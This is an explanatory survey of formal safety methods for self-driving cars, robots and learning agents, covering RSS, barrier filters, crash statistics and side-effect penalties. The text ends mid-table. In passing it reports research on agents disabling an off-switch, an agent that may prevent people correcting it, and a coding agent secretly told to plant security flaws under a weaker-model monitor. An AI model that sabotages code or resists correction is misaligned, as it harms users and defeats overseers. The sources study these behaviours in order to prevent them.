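A self-driving car could not use public roads if it had to avoid every situation in which another car might hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. Nothing that car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it. The paper therefore proposes the weaker aim that a car should never cause a collision, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do.

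Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the model assumes. The car behind, at speed v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. Before it starts braking it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ. A body that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. So the gap must be at least

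d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if this comes out negative. It is enough to compare the two stopping points. The front car brakes harder, so once the speeds are equal the gap only shrinks until both cars have stopped.

If two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the minimum gap depends on how each could move when the front car brakes. In this example, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a 0.5 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least about 43 metres to avoid a collision.

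Much of the 43-metre gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. If the rear car were also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 68 metres. And if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car may need 48 metres and have only 43. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in that case. They want regulators to set these values, because a cautious value holds up traffic and a less cautious one leaves more real situations outside the guarantee.

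When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response". After the response time, it brakes at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof starts from a safe position and goes step by step through time, showing that whenever the gap becomes too short, the response either restores it or stops the car before contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the argument in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proved that no collision occurs along the direction of the lane.

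Under RSS, a car is to blame for a collision if it failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation. A situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Say car B is 10 metres ahead of car A in the next lane and swerves across. The lengthwise gap was already too short, but that wasn't dangerous while the cars kept to their lanes. The situation becomes dangerous when the sideways gap also becomes too small, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways, which car A is already doing by driving straight. If B keeps moving across and they collide, B is responsible, although A must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another accident.

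A car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit, so the computation stays manageable in heavy traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that these limits never conflict.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a set of social norms that forbid aggressive driving but permit assertive driving. Because assertive driving is permitted, a plan can pass the RSS check and still lead to someone being seriously injured. For example, a car may drive through a crossing at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

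### A fail-safe manoeuvre kept ready

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, combined reachability with a backup and with legal assumptions like those of RSS. In each planning cycle, their program predicts every place other road users could reach without breaking the traffic rules. It then looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off from the intended path and brings the car to a safe state without entering any of those places. The car adopts the new path only if the program finds such a manoeuvre. Otherwise, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified in the previous cycle, so it always has one available.

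The approach builds on earlier work by Althoff and colleagues. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), the predictions in that work leave out behaviour for which the other road user would be solely responsible. The guarantee can therefore fail if another driver runs a red light, much as RSS can fail if another driver brakes too hard.

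RSS sets the response in advance with fixed formulas. Online verification searches for a manoeuvre that fits the actual road, which takes more computation but may find a swerve where a formula would only brake. Pek and colleagues tested online verification on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car carried out only safe paths, even with a planner that had no information about other road users. This is good evidence for their claim that the check can work with any planner, though we can't estimate an accident rate from a few difficult scenes.

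### Separation standards for robots

Factories use the same arithmetic. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes guidance on people working near robots that ISO had published separately in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. It also uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a blade.

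One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must slow down or stop before a person comes within a protective distance. This distance is the sum of how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot has stopped, plus allowances for sensor error. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s. The arm travels 10 centimetres in the 0.1 s it takes to react and another 15 centimetres in the 0.3 s it takes to stop. The person covers 64 centimetres in that time, so the protective distance is 89 centimetres before allowances.

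A second method permits contact but limits force and pressure according to the part of the body the robot might touch. This lets people work within arm's reach of a robot, which a separation distance would rule out. The revision shows that the industry has accepted these methods, but not how many injuries they prevent.

### Filters on learned robot policies

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into arm movements. These models have no built-in guarantee against knocking things over. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter called AEGIS to one of them, π0.5, without retraining it. A second model identifies the most hazardous obstacle in the scene. Depth cameras locate it, and the program encloses both the obstacle and the robot's hand in ellipsoids. The function h measures the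 gap between the two.

In 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the way, the filter raised the share without any collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent when the hand could move and turn, and from 18.7 to 77.9 per cent when it could only move. The filter took 0.356 milliseconds per step. When the hand could also turn, task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because an obstacle that the robot knocks over often hides the object it is supposed to fetch. On the longest tasks in that setting, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, after which the model behaves erratically.

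They also proved that the hand will never hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids fully enclose the hand and the correct obstacle. About three episodes in ten still had a collision. Sometimes the program picked the wrong object or underestimated its size, and the filter did nothing to stop the elbow or forearm from hitting something.

Later filters cover more of the arm. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects all of it, along with whatever it is holding. It also computes h, which is otherwise difficult to invent, by mapping occupied space with depth sensors and solving Poisson's equation, a standard equation of physics. The resulting function is smooth, zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. On the same set of scenes, collision-free episodes rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent. The guarantee still depends on the mapped obstacles being at least as large as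 the real ones.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested moving hazards and found a smaller gain. Across six simulated conditions, including one with a stationary hazard for comparison, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter also reduced task completion from 65 to 58 per cent in the condition where the hazard moved 150 millimetres. When the optimisation has no solution, Agarwal's program executes the unfiltered command because it has no verified backup to switch to. Agarwal therefore reports the lower collision rate as a measurement and claims no guarantee for moving hazards.

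These experiments run the same policy with and without the filter, so the improvement can be attributed to the filter. The collisions that still occur with the filter show how far the proofs are from covering a real kitchen.

### Crash data from driverless cars

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 per cent less frequent.

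There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. The company compiled the comparison itself, but from crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It also adjusted the human rate for the streets its cars use and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The insurers' research institute IIHS separately counted crashes from an earlier period. In its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers judged 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles serious enough for a police report.

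Waymo's published crash rates can't be used to determine how much of the difference between its cars and human drivers comes from any formal rule. Automation also rules out drinking and texting at the wheel, and the cars follow speed limits and can request information from a remote employee in a confusing situation. The published rates pool all software releases. Isolating the effect of one rule would require two fleets that differed only in that rule, driving on the same roads, and the data contain no such comparison.

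Rear-end collisions illustrate the problem because following-distance rules are meant to prevent them. Waymo's cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169. That is a 48 per cent reduction, compared with 96 per cent at intersections. But Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 may include cases in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, which no rule about the Waymo car's own following distance could have prevented.

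Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report on deaths separately. A car that averages one fatal crash per million hours still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million hours without one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted cars a thousand times safer than that. They calculated that demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's total, and that the driving would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation can't easily replace this driving, because a simulator that correctly predicts one driving policy's accidents may be wrong about the next policy's. These difficulties are the main argument for proving properties of the rule itself, though a proof can't establish that other drivers behave as the rule assumes.

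### The stove left on

A household robot could cook dinner, leave the gas burning and return to its charger without touching anyone. If h is defined by distance, the filter would allow every motion. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, an instruction that includes leaving an oven on with its door open. It points out that motion filters correct the action at the current moment and don't revise the plan as a whole.

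Barrier functions can also limit quantities other than distance. A designer could define h as how far a pan's temperature is below the oil's ignition point, and the filter would turn down the heat before the oil caught fire. But the designer has to think of the pan first, and the robot needs a model of how it heats up. For hazards other than collisions, engineers therefore work from an incomplete list, as do people who write rules in logic.

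Most of them would accept this, because they offer the filter as the lowest layer of a larger system. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes robots with a fast loop, in which barrier functions correct each movement, and a slower loop, in which a language model turns written safety rules into temporal logic. The division makes sense because a robot has no time to reason about language when a knife is falling, but does when a gas tap is open. The slower loop still has the harder job of recognising that a lit burner nobody is using is a problem, even if no one wrote a rule about burners.

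## Penalising change in general, without a list of harms

A robot with a general incentive to avoid large and lasting changes could have a reason to turn off a forgotten burner, even without a rule about burners. Designers try to create that incentive with an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world. They multiply this number by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result from the agent's reward. The weight sets how much task value the agent will give up to avoid one unit of change.

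Supporters of this approach accept that nobody can list every harm, but they argue that most harms close off possibilities. For example, nobody can cook in a kitchen that has burned down. An agent that keeps possibilities open should therefore avoid many harms that nobody named. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) add that designers often make mistakes in an agent's objective and correct them later. Correcting a factory robot's objective won't restore a machine it has already wrecked.

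### Counting changes

The simplest impact measure counts the differences between the present state and the initial one. This works for the household robot and its screwdriver. The robot loses 1 point by putting the tool back, but doing so restores three facts. If the designer applies the penalty once, at the end, any λ above one third is therefore enough to make the robot return it.

In other cases the number of changed facts is a poor guide to harm. Deleting the only copy of a file counts the same as deleting a spare copy, because each changes one fact. Changes the agent didn't cause also count, such as the moving hands of a clock, which Turner and colleagues mention and which would add to the penalty whatever the agent did. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a restaurant where a customer is about to eat sushi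 from a conveyor belt. An agent that loses points for every lasting difference from the initial state has a reason to take the sushi away.

A designer could instead penalise the agent only when it can no longer return to the initial state. The agent could then move things freely as long as it was able to move them back. But some tasks require an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Once the agent breaks the first egg, it has incurred the whole penalty, so it has no further reason to avoid damaging other things in the kitchen.

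### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues solve the omelette problem by asking how many states the agent can still reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is simply the chance that the agent can get there at all.

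The penalty compares the present state s with a baseline state b, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. Each term is the reachability that the agent has lost, and gains count as zero.

Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four possible states. With γ set to 1 and both vases intact in the baseline, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. Once it has broken both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. Moving a vase to another shelf would change the state but add no penalty, because the agent could move it back.

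If λ is well chosen, the agent can still make an omelette, because the reward can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs. It won't walk through a vase to save a few steps, because those steps are worth less than the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay forever. A slightly longer route pushed it to the side, where the agent could still move it. Neither route allowed a return to the exact initial state, so an agent penalised only for losing that state took the shortest route. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer one.

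### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. It then receives this reward for its real task:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / scale(s)

Here a₀ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i. The penalty adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, whether up or down. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, a₀), so the penalty is measured relative to what the agent could achieve if it first did nothing.

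Suppose a robot must carry a box past a vase. It earns 10 points for going straight through the vase, 8 for going round it and 0 for staying put. The auxiliary goals are putting flowers in the vase and recharging the battery.

| Action | Task reward | Q for flowers | Q for recharging | Total change | Change / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 |
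| Go round the vase | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |

The scale is 6 + 4 = 10. Going round takes the robot slightly further from both the vase and the charger, so it also has a small penalty. The robot's choice depends on λ:

| λ | Go through | Go round | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Go through |
| 2 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 0 | Go through |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 0 | Go round |
| 50 | −25 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

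The robot's choice changes at λ = 4, where going through and going round are both worth 7.2 points, and again at λ = 40, where it stops doing its job.

In this example one of the auxiliary goals involves the vase, so the designer has more or less named the harm. Turner and colleagues found that random goals can also work. For each auxiliary goal, they gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They tested the agents in five gridworlds, each designed to reveal one kind of bad behaviour. The agent received 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 points for the side effect.

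| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, looking one step ahead | AUP, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

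Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off loses nothing. It failed with the rescued vase because of the baseline that Turner and colleagues gave it. The one-step version of AUP failed the off-switch test because the agent had two steps to disable the switch. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling the switch immediately looked almost the same as waiting a step.

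Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in the crate test. They argue that if abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects". But a crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder, so even a few random goals are likely to include one that it affects. This is good evidence for the idea in worlds with a few dozen states, which the planning agents could model perfectly.

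### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because someone may want the agent to do another job in the same place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into a bonus for being able to complete an unknown second task:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = the expected value of γ to the power Nᵢ(s)

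Each possible future task i requires the agent to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from state s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s and 1 − γ otherwise. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal, so nobody had to predict the next task.

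This version brings back the problem of the sushi. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can't do any future task that involves it, so the agent earns a larger bonus by taking the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both then attempt the future task, and the real agent's bonus depends on whichever takes longer:

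Vᵢ(s, s′) = the expected value of γ to the power max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

Here s′ is the state the imaginary agent has reached. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the imaginary agent can never complete the task, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds. In such worlds, the bonus also produces the same behaviour as a relative reachability penalty with the same baseline.

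In one test, the agent had to collect two coins and could reach the coins faster by pushing two boxes into places from which it could not retrieve them. It caused two side effects per episode both without a bonus and with a bonus for being able to return to the initial state. With the exact future-task bonus, it caused none. When a neural network estimated that bonus, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects per episode. With three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but the network's estimate reduced the average from 3 to 1.04.

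### SafeLife

SafeLife is a benchmark of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Its levels have billions of possible states, and patterns can change on their own. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, stated that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

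Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward without anyone choosing what it should represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

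The agent earned points for building patterns or removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that had no effect on its reward. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with no penalty | AUP's side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
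| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

In the three levels without randomly appearing cells, an agent penalised for distance from the initial state matched or beat AUP on side effects but earned less reward. AUP's advantage was greatest where the world changed by itself. When cells appeared at random, the agent with the distance penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

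The results show that AUP can reduce side effects in a large world without information about which ones matter. They are weaker evidence for the idea that a random goal stands in for many others. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. Performance also varied with the levels. In a later set of runs, the default settings left just over half of the side effects on the first task, compared with 28 per cent in the earlier runs. Most tests also used the same levels for training and evaluation.

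### Newer versions

The older gridworld and SafeLife experiments trained small agents from scratch, while many current agents run on language models and act in settings where nobody can write down the states. Researchers who study these newer agents still cite the early measures. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists reachability penalties among earlier work on its problem. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests what language-model agents will give up to avoid killing animals, which SafeLife does not measure.

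*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's formula for language models by replacing the Q-values with scores from other models. In the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. About half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the patch it worked on longest. Ten calls to a weaker model scored each patch, and the penalty added up how far those scores differed from the scores for the patch written with the least effort, which never had a planted flaw. After each choice, the program learned whether the chosen patch had a planted flaw and adjusted λ.

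With a target of 5 per cent for flawed patches, the program chose them 5.0 per cent of the time and solved 14.3 per cent of the issues. Always choosing the least-effort patch solved 12.0 per cent. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0 per cent, but 55.0 per cent of those patches were flawed. The penalty therefore kept the program within the limit but lost most of the possible benefit. The scores measured how suspicious a patch looked, so this result supports AUP's formula more than the idea that keeping possibilities open prevents harm. A fixed increase in penalties may be much less effective. *TAP* (2026) multiplied the penalties for named violations by 4 or 8 during training, and most risky episodes still ended in a violation.

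AUP assumes that the agent can observe the whole state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes this assumption by comparing how well the agent expects to be able to achieve each auxiliary goal, given its beliefs before and after an action. Low impact ranks fourth of five objectives, below deferring to a person, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task. Nayebi proved that in a one-round game the best policy always gives minimising the impact penalty priority over the task. If the agent learns these objectives imperfectly, the upper bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the error.

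### Dependence on how the state is described

Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so the penalty depends on how the designer divides the world into states. When there are many vases, the penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first broken vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has broken nine has little reason to avoid breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with human feedback, but this again requires somebody to specify what matters.

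AUP avoids counting states, but it still depends on which changes the auxiliary rewards can reflect. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tried computing the auxiliary reward by applying a random formula directly to the image, without first compressing it with a trained network. This version cut side effects by 48 per cent when new cells appeared at random, but only slightly on the other tasks.

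Penalising changes to a very detailed description of the world can make an agent useless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that in a chaotic environment even an ordinary movement may eventually change the weather. An agent that can predict such changes is heavily penalised for almost everything it does. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight, λ, until the agent moves, the penalty may also become too small to prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues mention a proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than single predicted futures. Moving across a room may change the exact weather, but it hardly changes the chance of a storm. They knew of no implementation of this proposal.

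### Harms that close no options

A robot can harm people and still be able to do everything it could do before, for example by reading a private letter and putting it back, or by waking a baby every night.

An impact measure can also fail to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. No penalty weight λ solves this, because a high one shuts down the plant and a low one still allows the poison. AUP's designer could add an auxiliary goal that depends on clean water, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

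Preventing harm sometimes requires permanent damage. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) based a gridworld on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child trapped inside. In one layout, the vat stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with no penalty freed the trapped person in 98.7 per cent of episodes because the vat was in its way. With an AUP-style penalty, it left nearly every vat intact and freed the person in 0.3 per cent. Adding a reward for improving the other person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent, and the agent still left empty vats alone.

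Supporters can reply that an impact measure is meant to supplement the rest of an agent's objective. That is a fair response to the examples of the letter and the baby, which a designer can cover with ordinary rules. It is less convincing for the example of the trapped person, because the penalty made that outcome worse.

### The work of computing the penalty

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. The drone task used to test probabilistic shields has about 87,000 states, so it would require roughly 7.6 billion values. AUP needs only one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, and in SafeLife it increased training time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per run.

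The agent must also learn these values before the penalty can work. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that an agent can do damage while it learns in the real world, and that values learned in a simulator may be wrong elsewhere. They add that predictions of delayed effects become less reliable the further ahead they go. This is a particular problem for the future-task method, because the imaginary agent's path starts at the beginning of the task. Overman and Bayati avoid learning Q-values by using existing models as scorers, but the penalty then depends on which effects those models detect.

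### Whose possibilities stay open

All three original measures count what the acting agent can do. If the household robot keeps the screwdriver, relative reachability with γ set to 1 gives a penalty of zero because the robot can still put it back later, even though the person who wants to assemble a bed still has no screwdriver.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, explain why a designer might nevertheless want an agent to protect its own options. They imagine a game in which the agent is unsure of its true goal, and at each step there is a probability p that a person reveals it. Until then, the best policy maximises

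(1 − p) · (average reward in s over the possible goals) + p · (average value the agent could achieve from s once it knew the goal)

with later steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. They compare this to a driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely customers are within easy reach. The agent keeps its options open so that it can serve the person once it knows what they want.

The argument assumes that the agent cannot affect when the person reveals the goal. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which shares our environment and maximises its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested the opposite incentive, a penalty for getting into positions where the agent could easily cause side effects. AUP partly combines the two ideas by penalising gains in ability as well as losses, which is why the planning version did not interfere with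 the off-switch.

Penalising changes in an agent's own abilities protects people from an agent that gains too much power, but not from one that harms them while its abilities stay the same. A robot that can step over a cable loses no abilities by stretching it across a corridor that someone in a wheelchair needs to use.

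## Preserving what other agents are able to do

Klassen and colleagues describe a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object but shorter agents can't, so a penalty based only on the robot's own abilities would be small or zero.

People who want agents to preserve what others can do argue that a side effect is bad only if it is bad for someone, so the acting agent should check whether others can still reach their goals once it has finished. This one test can cover many harms that a list of rules would have to name separately. For example, a locked door, a patch of oil and a missing key can each keep a person out of a room. Changes that hinder nobody pass the test.

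### Facts, goals and policies

Klassen and colleagues express this idea in classical planning. Planners call a fact that can change a fluent. Let s₀ be the state before the plan and s₁ the state after it. Suppose the household robot returns the screwdriver to the bottom drawer instead of the top one:

| Type of side effect | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent side effect | A fact differs between s₀ and s₁, and the goal did not ask for the change | "Screwdriver in top drawer" is now false |
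| Goal side effect | Another agent could reach a goal g from s₀ but can't reach it from s₁ | None, because someone who wants to assemble a bed can search the drawers |
| Policy side effect | Another agent's policy would have reached g from s₀ but doesn't reach it from s₁ | Someone who only ever looks in the top drawer can't assemble the bed |

If a goal is out of reach, every policy for reaching it fails too. The reverse is not true, as the screwdriver shows.

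To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of an agent i and a goal g that the agent might have, and gives each pair a weight w(g, i). The score of a plan is

Σ w(g, i) · [1 if agent i can no longer reach g after the plan, otherwise 0]

A goal-preserving plan achieves the acting agent's own goal with the lowest possible score. If the weights are the probabilities that each pair comes next, this plan maximizes the chance that the next agent can still do what it wants. The weights can also represent how important it is to keep an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it. A similar score for policies defines a policy-preserving plan.

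### The truck and the animals

In the main example, a robot truck has to drive across a grid to a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Each of these three goals has a weight of 1.

If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three goals, so the plan scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells after driving over them. In one plan, it cleans three cells so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. Only the wood is still out of reach, so the score falls to 1. However, the raccoon can't take its original path, so this plan has two policy side effects.

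Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* shows that the truck could instead clean a different set of three cells, which would preserve both of the beaver's goals but not the raccoon's. With equal weights this plan also scores 1, so the planner could choose either. To preserve all three goals, the truck would have to clean a fourth cell.

### Letting each agent try its goal

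A standard planner can minimise the total cost of a sequence of actions, but it has no fact that means "the beaver can still reach the tree". Klassen and colleagues solve this by compiling the problem, which means rewriting it as one that a standard planner can handle. In the rewritten problem the planner has to find plans for the animals too, and it pays for each goal it gives up on:

1. The truck acts first, until its own goal is true.
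2. A "clone" action copies the truth value of every fact and ends the truck's turn.
3. A "reset" action restores the copied state and gives one animal a turn.
4. The animal uses its own actions to try to reach one of its goals.
5. The planner marks that goal with a tick or a cross. A tick is free but requires the goal to be true. A cross has no such requirement but costs the goal's weight. Either mark ends the turn, and the planner must reset the state before the next attempt.
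6. The plan is complete when every goal has a mark.

For the plan that saves the tree and the fountain, the compiled version looks like this:

| Part of the compiled plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| The truck drives to the factory and cleans three cells | 0 |
| Clone the state | 0 |
| Reset; the beaver walks to the tree; tick | 0 |
| Reset; oil blocks the beaver's way to the wood; cross | 1 |
| Reset; the raccoon walks to the fountain; tick | 0 |

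The direct route would need three crosses and have a cost of 3. Klassen and colleagues proved that the lowest-cost compiled plan always begins with a goal-preserving plan for the original problem. The truck carries out only the part before the copy, and the rest is a test. Driving and cleaning have zero cost here, so the truck would take a detour of any length to keep one more goal achievable.

Some of the 12 small problems used to test the method appear below. "Fewest changes" means a plan with as few fluent side effects as possible. The times are for planning only.

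| Problem | Standard plan: goals lost | Time | Fewest changes: goals lost | Time | Goal-preserving: goals lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 0.5 s | 3 | 20.2 s | 1 | 38.0 s |
| Floor tiles A | 0 | 0.5 s | 1 | 16.9 s | 0 | 56.4 s |
| Floor tiles C | 1 | 0.5 s | 0 | 18.5 s | 0 | 97.2 s |
| Storage C | 2 | 0.4 s | 0 | 7.0 s | 0 | 16.2 s |
| Storage C, with three times as many objects | 2 | 0.4 s | 0 | 163.5 s | 0 | 53.7 s |

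In the wildlife problem, minimising changes reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but saved none of the animals' goals. In the first floor-tile problem, it prevented another agent from achieving a goal that was still achievable under the standard plan. These cases support the claim that the amount a plan changes is a poor guide to whom it harms. In seven of the 12 problems, though, the standard plan made no other agent's goal unachievable, so the extra computation saved no goals.

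The rise from 0.5 to 38 seconds is partly due to a change of planner. Klassen and colleagues switched because the goal-preserving problems need a kind of action that the planner used for the other tests can't handle. The task is also larger, because the planner has to plan for every listed goal as well as its own. Irrelevant objects also slowed their program. Tripling the number of objects in the storage problem raised the time needed to rewrite that problem from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds.

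### Learning to be considerate

A learning agent has a reward to maximise and may have no model to plan with. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, adapt the idea by giving the agent a bonus when it finishes, based on how well others can expect to do from there:

reward = α₁ · R(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′) if s′ ends the task, and α₁ · R(s, a, s′) if it doesn't

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other agents' prospects count. To define F, let V(s′) be the total reward another agent can expect from s′. The acting agent may be unsure who comes next or what they want, so it has several possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). Alamdari and colleagues consider three versions:

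| F(s′) | What the acting agent does with a doll that six agents want to play with |
|---|---|
| Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average prospect | Leaves it close to most of the agents' entrances |
| The lowest V(s′) | Leaves it where the agent furthest away has the shortest walk |
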